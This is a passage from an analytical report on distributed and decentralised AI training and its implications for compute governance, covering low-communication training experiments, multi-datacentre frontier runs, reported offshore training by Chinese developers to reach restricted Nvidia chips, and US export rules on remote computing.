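Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model seven times as large, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They call its training the largest collaborative run over the internet so far. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval and earn rewards managed through a blockchain. Each round had up to 20 contributors, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 participants took part over the whole run.

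Because strangers could join, a validator program tested samples of the submitted updates. It checked whether an update reduced the model's error, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. A participant whose update failed the second check had probably copied someone else's work. The best updates went into the average, scaled so that no single participant could dominate it. Participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service.

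#### How Covenant-72B compressed its updates

From each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This comes to 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept what they had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes. Keeping it matters because simply dropping values had worked badly in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments.

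Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They say each participant's connection was limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These speeds are too slow for the reported time. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 GB, and each participant downloads up to 19 of them. At 500 Mbit/s, the downloads would take ten minutes, after an upload of more than two minutes, and the chips would compute for only a little over 60% of the time. The reported 70 seconds would fit a limit of about 500 megabytes per second, eight times as fast. The run shows that strangers can train a large model together, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so efficiently on ordinary connections.

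#### How good the model was

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU. Two models of similar size trained in conventional clusters, K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scored 65.5% and 65.6%, although both were trained on more text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, Covenant-72B scored lower, at 80.6% compared with 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in their data and training methods. The comparison makes a large loss of quality unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

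Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored only 24.2% on MMLU in the same comparison, no better than guessing. It used a different training method, which compresses the updates but exchanges them at every step. The score alone doesn't show whether the method, the data or something else was at fault.

### Sites that don't wait for each other

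In the original DiLoCo, the slowest site holds up all the others, and a failed site can stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this dependence. A central program, the "syncer", collects a fragment of the model from whichever sites are ready. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result back. The sites keep training throughout. A site that drops out rejoins later with old weights and receives the updates it missed.

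A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on text tests after decoupled training on eight groups of chips with no failures, compared with 70.1% after ordinary training. On tests with images, it averaged 58.8% after decoupled training and 58.7% after ordinary training. The two methods also gave similar results for models of up to 9 billion weights.

The team then simulated a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The decoupled system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the surviving chips. The team used only thousands of real chips and imitated the failures by discarding parts of each batch.

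A test more relevant to cross-border runs varied the number of sites during training. Training began with four groups of chips, and up to twelve more joined at intervals, as they might if spare capacity became available at night. With total computation held constant, the twelve extra groups shortened training by 38%, compared with 20% for the ordinary method. The final scores hardly changed. A developer could use the same procedure to add a rented cluster in another country halfway through a run.

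The new cluster wouldn't need identical chips either. The team combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest group about 18% behind the fastest. At first the syncer often updated the model with the work of just one group, and the average text score fell from 54.4% to 51.4%. When it waited briefly for other groups to finish, the score rose to 55.3%, and no chips sat idle.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) adds a test over real distances, in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, connected by lines of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The run had one owner and stayed in one country, but the method technically requires neither, and a line of the same speed between countries would carry the same traffic.

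### Reinforcement learning

Developers usually follow the main training of a language model, called pre-training, with reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Much of the work is generating the answers, which a machine can do without exchanging gradients with other machines.

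A developer can keep the gradient calculations at one site and generate the answers the model trains on at others. The distant machines receive new weights from time to time and send back text. A model with 32 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 64 GB, which can be sent in about nine minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Ten thousand answers of 5,000 tokens each would take up about 200 MB and could be returned in less than two seconds at the same speed. The machines can also keep working with slightly outdated weights until the new ones arrive, and if one machine is slow, the others can still deliver their answers.

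*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights on a global network that anyone could join. The report calls reinforcement learning "inherently more asynchronous" than other training and so well suited to scattered machines. The two-data-centre test in *TensorHub* followed the same pattern.

Reinforcement learning across distant sites still requires pre-training, because it starts with a model that can already generate plausible answers. It also spreads the weights more widely, because every site that generates answers usually needs a full copy of the model, even if it computes no gradients.

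### The gap to frontier scale

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. This rule makes it possible to compare the largest experiments with the Llama run, and most totals in this table are estimates based on it.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Sites or separate groups | FLOP | Llama run was larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 80 billion | 2 | 2 × 10²¹ | 19,000 times |
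| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 200 billion | up to 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3,200 times |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 3 × 10²² | 1,300 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | 6 × 10²² | 630 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 80 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | – |

Even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At its average level of participation, the run must have taken about 80 days. The same participants would have needed more than 17 years to do the computation in the 2024 Llama run.

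The difference in hardware is also large. In the two case studies in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey, Llama 3 used more than 140 times as many H100 chips as INTELLECT-1. Companies that train frontier models at several data centres have not published controlled comparisons like those of Google's researchers. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues listed the true performance of such models and the scalability of the training as open questions. The 2026 experiments answer them for models of modest size and up to about 20 sites.

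#### What each extra site costs

Adding participants would do less to close the gap as their number grew. In the 2023 experiments, going from one group of chips to eight lowered the perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02. Going from eight to 64 took eight times the computation and lowered it only to 14.96.

The scaling study's formula for ordinary training gives a rough estimate of how much computation is wasted by splitting a run between sites. In the formula, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.095, where N is the number of weights, and the amount of text grows in proportion to N. Making up for a loss 1% too high then takes about 23% more computation. By this estimate, matching the loss of ordinary training takes about a quarter more computation with eight sites at 2.4 billion weights, and about 6% more with four sites at 10 billion. Differences in loss that look negligible can therefore require considerable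 extra computation, though extending the formula to frontier models is a guess.

Unreliable participants also make training harder. *Agora* (2026) describes a system intended for thousands of consumer devices. In tests with a model of 1 billion weights, training tolerated machines that differed in speed by a factor of ten. It deteriorated when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange, and recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

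*Agora* also addresses a limit on how small a site can be. In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model, which is why participants in Covenant-72B needed eight powerful chips each. *Agora* instead splits the model into successive stages and runs them on different machines. The machines then have to exchange intermediate results continually, which the system compresses about a hundredfold to fit through an internet connection.

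The evidence is therefore strongest for training across a few large sites. If the results at 10 billion weights hold for larger models, a developer with four clusters of several thousand GPUs each might lose about 5 to 10% of the computation. Clusters of that size are also the easiest to detect. Spreading the same work over hundreds of small clusters would make the developer harder to find, but none of these experiments has trained a large model across nearly that many sites.

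## How companies spread frontier runs over several data centres

Low-communication training has so far produced only models well below the frontier, but companies have trained frontier models across more than one data centre since at least 2023. Google did so by connecting its data centres with lines fast enough for the chips to exchange gradients at every step, as they would in a single building.

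### Google and OpenAI

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centres, using its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company's technical report, Google split the model's calculations among chips within large groups called superpods, and used data parallelism between superpods. Google's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

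*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with newer TPUs, in pods of 8,960. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Google attributes about half of the lost time to regrouping the chips after faults, and the other half to rare cases in which regrouping failed. It lists no loss from the links between data centres, although the time counted as computing may include some waiting for gradients.

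These data centres may have been close together. *Multi-Datacenter Training*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, and another about 50 miles away. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computation AI uses, Sevilla and Troynikov suspect that Gemini 2.5 used two to four neighbouring buildings and about 40 megawatts. If the power estimate is right, Google probably didn't split the run for lack of power, since single sites of that size already existed.

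OpenAI split the GPT-4.5 run because it had no single cluster large enough. In a discussion transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, recalled that the team "had to go to multicluster training". Two clusters can be on the same campus, so his remark doesn't establish that the run spanned a long distance. Kryś and colleagues also count Gemini 1.5 as a run over several data centres, but the distances between them aren't public either.

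### Microsoft's linked sites

Microsoft has been more open about distance. In October 2025, it began operating a data centre in Atlanta that is directly connected to a similar one in Wisconsin, both part of a series called Fairwater. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, a distance that a signal in optical fibre covers in about 6 milliseconds.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and electric power as the reasons for building data centres so far apart. In it, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says that developers will need to train across regions, and that nobody has "really run into that problem yet" because earlier runs were smaller.

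Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network between the sites and says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. GPUs within a site communicate at 800 Gbit/s, but neither article gives the capacity of the line between sites, which can't be worked out from the fibre mileage. Neither article names a finished model trained at both sites. The articles are good evidence that Microsoft is investing in long-distance training, but they don't report how well it works.

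Two tests have covered similar distances. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights between two data centres 1,000 km apart in May 2025, according to Sevilla and Troynikov. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo across four American regions with a much smaller model.

None of these accounts describes a run that crossed a national border. The Fairwater sites that Microsoft has connected or plans to connect are all in the United States, although the company calls the system "planet-scale". The disclosures show that companies can train a frontier model across several data centres. They are weaker evidence that no company has trained across a border, because a developer that did so might have commercial or legal reasons not to disclose it.

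### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Sevilla and Troynikov calculated whether a developer who couldn't get 10 gigawatts of power at one site could spread a training run over many sites instead. They call this "decentralized" training, but it is distributed training because one developer controls every site.

They chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A developer would build a data centre near each plant and connect the data centres in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Together, the sites could power about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs. At 30% of their rated speed, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

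The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites exchange gradients after every step, so fewer steps mean fewer exchanges. Larger batches of text reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch improves the update very little. Sevilla and Troynikov extrapolated from published experiments to a maximum useful batch of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

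They wanted each exchange to take no more than 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second. Each number in the gradient takes up 16 bits, and each line between neighbouring sites carries 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second in each direction. The exchange takes

(72 × 10¹² × 16) / (6 × 10¹⁵) + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds,

where 0.024 seconds is the time that a signal needs to travel 4,800 km. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges, the run would last at most five days longer than it would at a single site.

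The network would cost about $410 million, made up of $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of GPUs another $150 billion. The network therefore adds less than 1% to the cost of construction.

#### Where the estimate could fail

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Sevilla and Troynikov mention that DeepSeek's V3 model used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If batches could be no larger, each step would take only 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would lengthen the run by about 80%. The developer would then need faster lines or a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. The estimate assumes that the developer uses no such method and doesn't send gradients while the chips compute.

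Sevilla and Troynikov don't expect these particular power plants to give up so much capacity, and they acknowledge that getting permits for fibre across many states would be complicated. A network also adds parts that can fail. They think companies will build the largest single sites they can and spread a run only when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

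#### The same run across a border

All 23 sites are in one country, but the calculation would hardly change if the ring crossed a land border. Fibre delays a signal by the same amount per kilometre on both sides of a border, and the cost of laying it depends on local conditions. The extra difficulties would be legal and administrative.

Spreading a run across an ocean is harder because undersea cables carry much less data than the lines in the example. MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits (2 × 10¹⁴ bits) per second, so the imagined run would need 30 such cables. With only one cable, sending the gradient would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the step. Exchanging updates every 100 steps would reduce the waiting to about 1% of the run, if low-communication training worked at that scale.

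One cable would be ample for a smaller model. A gradient for Llama 3.1 405B is 810 GB, which MAREA could carry in 0.03 seconds. The signal would take another 0.06 seconds to cross the ocean and return, so two sites would lose less than 2% of their time at Meta's pace of six seconds per step. With a tenth of the cable's capacity, they would lose about 6%. A developer could train a model of that size on both sides of the Atlantic by the ordinary method if it could rent the capacity and had a large enough cluster at each end.

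### Many sites with few owners

Spreading a run over more sites doesn't necessarily involve more owners. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published by Transformer in March 2025, reports that the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even when they combine several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Firms that rent out chips know which customers use large amounts, and could share that information to catch a customer who divides a run among several firms.

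Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Part III* of a series on hardware that can prove how a chip has been used. They expect a census of AI chips to be fairly easy, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them, mostly in large data centres, and export controls already require these companies to keep records. They concede that a census would miss some chips, especially if a government ran a secret data centre or pressed companies to falsify their records.

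Epoch AI used public information to list 86 data centre sites in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government that could demand records should be able to find more than outside researchers can.

Heim and Pilz argue less convincingly that a developer who used many smaller data centres would need large, visible construction projects to connect them with fibre. Microsoft partly used cables it had bought years earlier, and Kryś and colleagues point to large amounts of unused fibre already in the ground. Low-communication training can also work over much slower lines, as in Google's test across four regions. The data centres would still be hard to hide, but the connections between them might not attract attention.

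The company that owns the chips may also not be the one training on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, separately from Epoch's earlier figures on who owns the chips. A developer could rent chips from a different company in each of two countries, and neither government would see the whole run unless the two governments exchanged records. The small number of owners makes such an exchange more practical, but governments would still have to arrange it.

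### How far decentralised runs lag behind

The argument about ownership would be much weaker if large numbers of people could pool their own chips to train a frontier model, but they are still far from able to do so. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the total for Covenant-72B. Companies have released stronger models since Grok 4 without publishing their training compute, so the real gap may be wider. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares Covenant-72B's quality to that of a model users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

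The networks are also small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest active one, on which Covenant-72B was training at the time, achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A frontier data centre such as Microsoft's Atlanta site could achieve about 300 times that.

#### Whether the gap will close

According to the same article, the computation used in decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would match frontier runs in around the middle of 2031.

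Recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B, completed by March 2026, used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than that of frontier runs. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but the twentyfold average includes growth from the very small experiments of 2020, when rapid growth was easier.

Epoch AI thinks that the main obstacle is gathering enough chips. For example, Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen Covenant-72B's training schedule because fewer participants were active than they had planned for. Adding participants would also reduce efficiency. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a conventional run to reach the same performance. Prime Intellect trained its later INTELLECT-3 model in a conventional cluster.

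Two earlier projects indicate how large such networks could become. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kryś and colleagues warn that this is only a rough guide, because protein simulation and AI training are very different tasks. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that this sum could pay for a site capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. People run this equipment to earn money, and decentralised AI projects would need to offer a comparable reward.

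Reinforcement learning could make training easier to spread over several sites because it needs less traffic between them. In INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, the machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that trained the model. Transformer gives the growth of reinforcement learning as the main reason its reassuring conclusion might not last, although Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told the publication that the effect was highly uncertain. Large companies can adopt any method that improves scattered training, so technical progress alone wouldn't close the gap.

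Decentralised training could still affect regulation without reaching the frontier. At the recent pace of growth, a decentralised run would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028, and at the longer-term pace in the spring of 2027. The resulting model would probably be well behind the best of its time but large enough for the law to cover, even if no single company were in charge of it.

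## Reported cases of training abroad to reach restricted chips

No frontier developer has disclosed a training run that crossed a national border. The evidence that large runs cross borders comes from newspapers and officials. Nearly all of it concerns Chinese companies, which can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, and most of it describes offshore runs.

### Why Chinese developers train abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. These rules applied to the chips themselves. A company that rented chips in Malaysia didn't take delivery of them, and US law didn't treat using them over a network as an export.

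In its last days, the Biden administration tried to close this gap with the "diffusion rule", which would have capped the number of American chips that particular countries could buy. It would also have set conditions on how foreign buyers used the chips, possibly including a ban on Chinese customers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the caps, and instead warned American companies to take steps against customers who used American chips to train Chinese models. Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) that several intermediaries usually stood between the chipmaker and the Chinese user, so it was unclear whether anyone was breaking US rules. A US rule on remote computing followed only in November 2026.

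Developers had plenty of capacity to choose from. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, about as much as London and Frankfurt together. Much of it served other purposes, but the GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed less than 1% as much power. In March and April 2025, Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan, more than in the whole of 2024. Some investors bought chips to rent them out. One fund found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. An investor told Huang and Lin that the fund had urged him to act "before the rules tighten up".

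### Hard drives flown to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer that Huang and Lin don't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to train a model. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

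The team carried the data by hand because they expected an internet transfer to take months, as it would have at 100 Mbit/s. Before the trip, they spent more than eight weeks in China improving the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left the country.

Huang and Lin don't identify the chips or the model. If each server held eight H100s working at the speed Meta achieved, the 300 servers could have performed about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is nearly all the time between the flight and the article, and the run would have stayed below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Huang and Lin also don't say whether the engineers brought back the optimizer state. The model had about 150 billion weights if the 300 GB they brought back contained only 16-bit weights, but only about 21 billion if it was a full checkpoint.

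The developer had used the same data centre since July 2024, first through a subsidiary in Singapore and later through a company it registered in Malaysia. On paper, the data centre's customer was therefore a local firm. A know-your-customer rule would have revealed the developer only if it required the data centre to find out who controlled that firm.

The account of the trip comes from unnamed people involved in the preparations. A corporate registry document supports what they said about the Malaysian company, but not their claims about the training. Neither the US Commerce Department nor Malaysia's trade ministry responded to Huang and Lin. A week later, Malaysia was checking the claims, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

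### Alibaba and ByteDance

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were also training their latest language models abroad, in data centres across South-east Asia (reprinted in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). It cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, who also said that offshore training had increased steadily since the restriction on the H20. Neither company responded to the newspaper, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story (Tanna, *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips*, 2025).

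Chinese companies typically leased space in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated, which kept the arrangement within US export rules. One operator in Singapore called it "all legally compliant". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the newspaper that quoted him also described the arrangement as legal.

The article describes a data-centre boom in Singapore and Malaysia but doesn't identify which sites trained the two companies' models, Qwen and Doubao, how many chips they used, or how the weights returned to China. How the weights returned hardly matters for Qwen, because Alibaba lets anyone download the model.

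DeepSeek trained its models in China, according to people with knowledge of the matter, and had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the US restrictions. Chinese technology companies are also not allowed to send private data abroad, so a company that wants to customise a model with a Chinese client's data must do that training in China. A company might therefore train a model's general abilities in Malaysia and then train it further in China.

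This is the closest any of the reports comes to a sequential run. However, the developer would move a finished model between two stages of training, so it wouldn't need to pause a run or send its optimizer state. The article doesn't name any model that was trained this way.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

In another investigation, the Wall Street Journal traced a set of Nvidia chips from a seller in California to their user, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. According to PC Gamer's summary, the American server maker Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200 chips, with 72 GPUs in each rack (2,304 in total), to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent company. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the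 arrangement legal.

Tom's Hardware describes the chips as operated from Jakarta, so PC Gamer's statement that they "made their way to China" seems to be a mistake. If the chips stayed in Indonesia, only data, commands and results crossed the border.

The case is evidence that a Chinese developer could obtain a large foreign cluster, but neither summary describes a finished training run there. At the speed Sevilla and Troynikov assumed for this generation of chips, the cluster's 2,304 GPUs could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, large enough for regulators to care about, in about 32 days.

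### The allegation about Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot claimed that it came close to the best American systems. Five days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, accused the company of training it on the outputs of Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. He also claimed that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the US doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to Chinese companies.

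The difference between "acquired" and "accessed" matters legally because buying the servers without a licence would have broken US export rules, while renting them in Thailand was still legal in July 2026. Kratsios didn't say that the servers Moonshot acquired were the ones in Thailand. He said only that they were "likely" used for training, and he didn't mention K3 in the sentence about chips. Later accounts were less cautious. Stan (2026), for example, writes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned chips.

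The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips.

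#### A second account of the chips

On 31 July, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, these chips supplied a key part of the computing power behind the Kimi models. They were from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Rooprai writes that Alibaba told Reuters the claim that it had supplied H200s, the most capable Hopper chips, was "completely groundless", and that Reuters could not confirm Bloomberg's story. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* points out that Alibaba didn't deny providing 20,000 Nvidia chips of some kind.

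One of Bloomberg's sources said that Moonshot could also access Blackwell chips through South-east Asia, but it was unclear whether the company rented or bought them. *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*, in the newsletter Asia Tech Review, concludes that no outsider knows which chips trained the model.

The two accounts can both be true. Moonshot might have trained K3 on Alibaba's chips and used the Thai ones for experiments or another model, or it might have done part of the K3 run on each. If the run was split and the clusters were in different countries, K3's training would count as a sequential or distributed run, but neither Kratsios nor Bloomberg's sources claim that this happened.

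#### Chips inside China

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on financing documents for 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. According to Stan's account of the documents, Moonshot signed a deal in August to rent the servers for $64.8 million. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

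If Moonshot rented those servers in August, it can't have trained K3 on them, because it had released the model in July. The reported price was about $2 million per server, roughly four and a half times the American rate, so a Chinese developer that could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia or Thailand would have had a strong reason to do so.

### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents out computing power and isn't known for training models itself. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). At the price Indosat paid, $3 billion would buy about 70,000 GPUs. Some of Megaspeed's assets may not be chips, so this figure indicates only the scale of the business.

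The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025, citing more than half a dozen unnamed officials and other people, that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police confirmed publicly that they were investigating possible breaches of local law. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials had noticed Megaspeed imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold.

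In November 2026, the US government confirmed much of this. It had begun investigating in 2024 and carried out an in-person check with local police in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in late November, while Singapore continued its own inquiry, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Blacklisting is an administrative decision that doesn't require a court to find that the company broke the law.

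Megaspeed says it follows US export rules. On 12 November it announced that it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and assess its compliance, but it didn't disclose how many it owns. Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether the company's Malaysian subsidiary sent imported servers to other countries. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the servers had left Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

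Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police need evidence of fraud or another local offence. Malaysia has required permits to export advanced American AI chips since July 2025, but this requirement doesn't apply to foreign customers who use the chips without moving them out of the country.

Whether the case involves mobile training runs depends on where the chips went. If Chinese developers used them in South-east Asia, Megaspeed may have hosted offshore runs on a large scale, and renting out the chips was probably legal at the time. If someone shipped the chips to China, as US authorities suspect, this was ordinary smuggling, and the developers could have trained their models in China. The inventory might show where the chips are now, but not which models customers had trained on them.

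### Evidence for whole runs and for moves midway

| Case | What crossed a border | Who owned the chips | Way across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives in Malaysia | Engineers and data went out, weights came back | Not reported; the developer rented them | Offshore run |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Not reported in detail | Typically non-Chinese data-centre companies | Offshore run |
| INF Tech | Probably data, commands and results | Indosat | Offshore run, if INF Tech trained a model there |
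| Kimi K3 | Not reported in detail | Unclear | Offshore run, if Moonshot trained in Thailand |
| Megaspeed | Remote use, the chips themselves, or both | Megaspeed | Offshore runs or smuggling |

The reports make it likely that Chinese companies moved whole runs abroad because of US export controls. The hard-drive story describes the whole trip abroad and back, and the Financial Times' sources linked the growth of offshore training to a particular restriction. The evidence that companies trained abroad is stronger than the evidence that this restriction was the reason, because South-east Asian capacity was growing quickly anyway, and Alibaba and ByteDance also needed foreign data centres to serve their foreign customers.

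None of the reports documents a sequential run, but that is only weak evidence that such runs don't happen. Journalists found these cases through server sales, leases, company registers, import figures and people who had taken part. A developer that already rents two clusters can send a checkpoint between them without buying or shipping anything, and only a few engineers need to know. The press also concentrates on Chinese companies and banned chips. If a European company moved a run from Norway to Canada for cheaper electricity, it might not break any rules, and few newspapers would have reason to report it.

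Chinese developers also had little reason to move a run midway. They could legally rent a foreign cluster for the whole run, so starting at home on scarcer chips would only have added work. A developer would have much more reason to move if it lost its cluster during a run because the provider cancelled the contract or a government changed the law. The lack of reported cases from before November 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what developers will do now that the US has a rule on remote computing.

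## How US export rules came to cover remote computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which left Chinese developers free to rent American chips abroad. The regulations apply when someone sends goods, software or technology out of the United States, or moves them within or between foreign countries. For many years, BIS held that renting out computing power did not count as either.

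BIS set out this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing and confirmed it in 2014, according to an alert by the American law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Another firm's alert, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes BIS as writing that computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider ships and transmits nothing to the user. BIS similarly held that a company wasn't exporting a program by letting foreigners use it on the company's American server, provided they couldn't download it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) notes that cloud companies built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

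### The 2023 control on chips "for an entity"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) added a control based on who the chips are for. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips even to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Lawyers call such firms covered companies. Group D:5 consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

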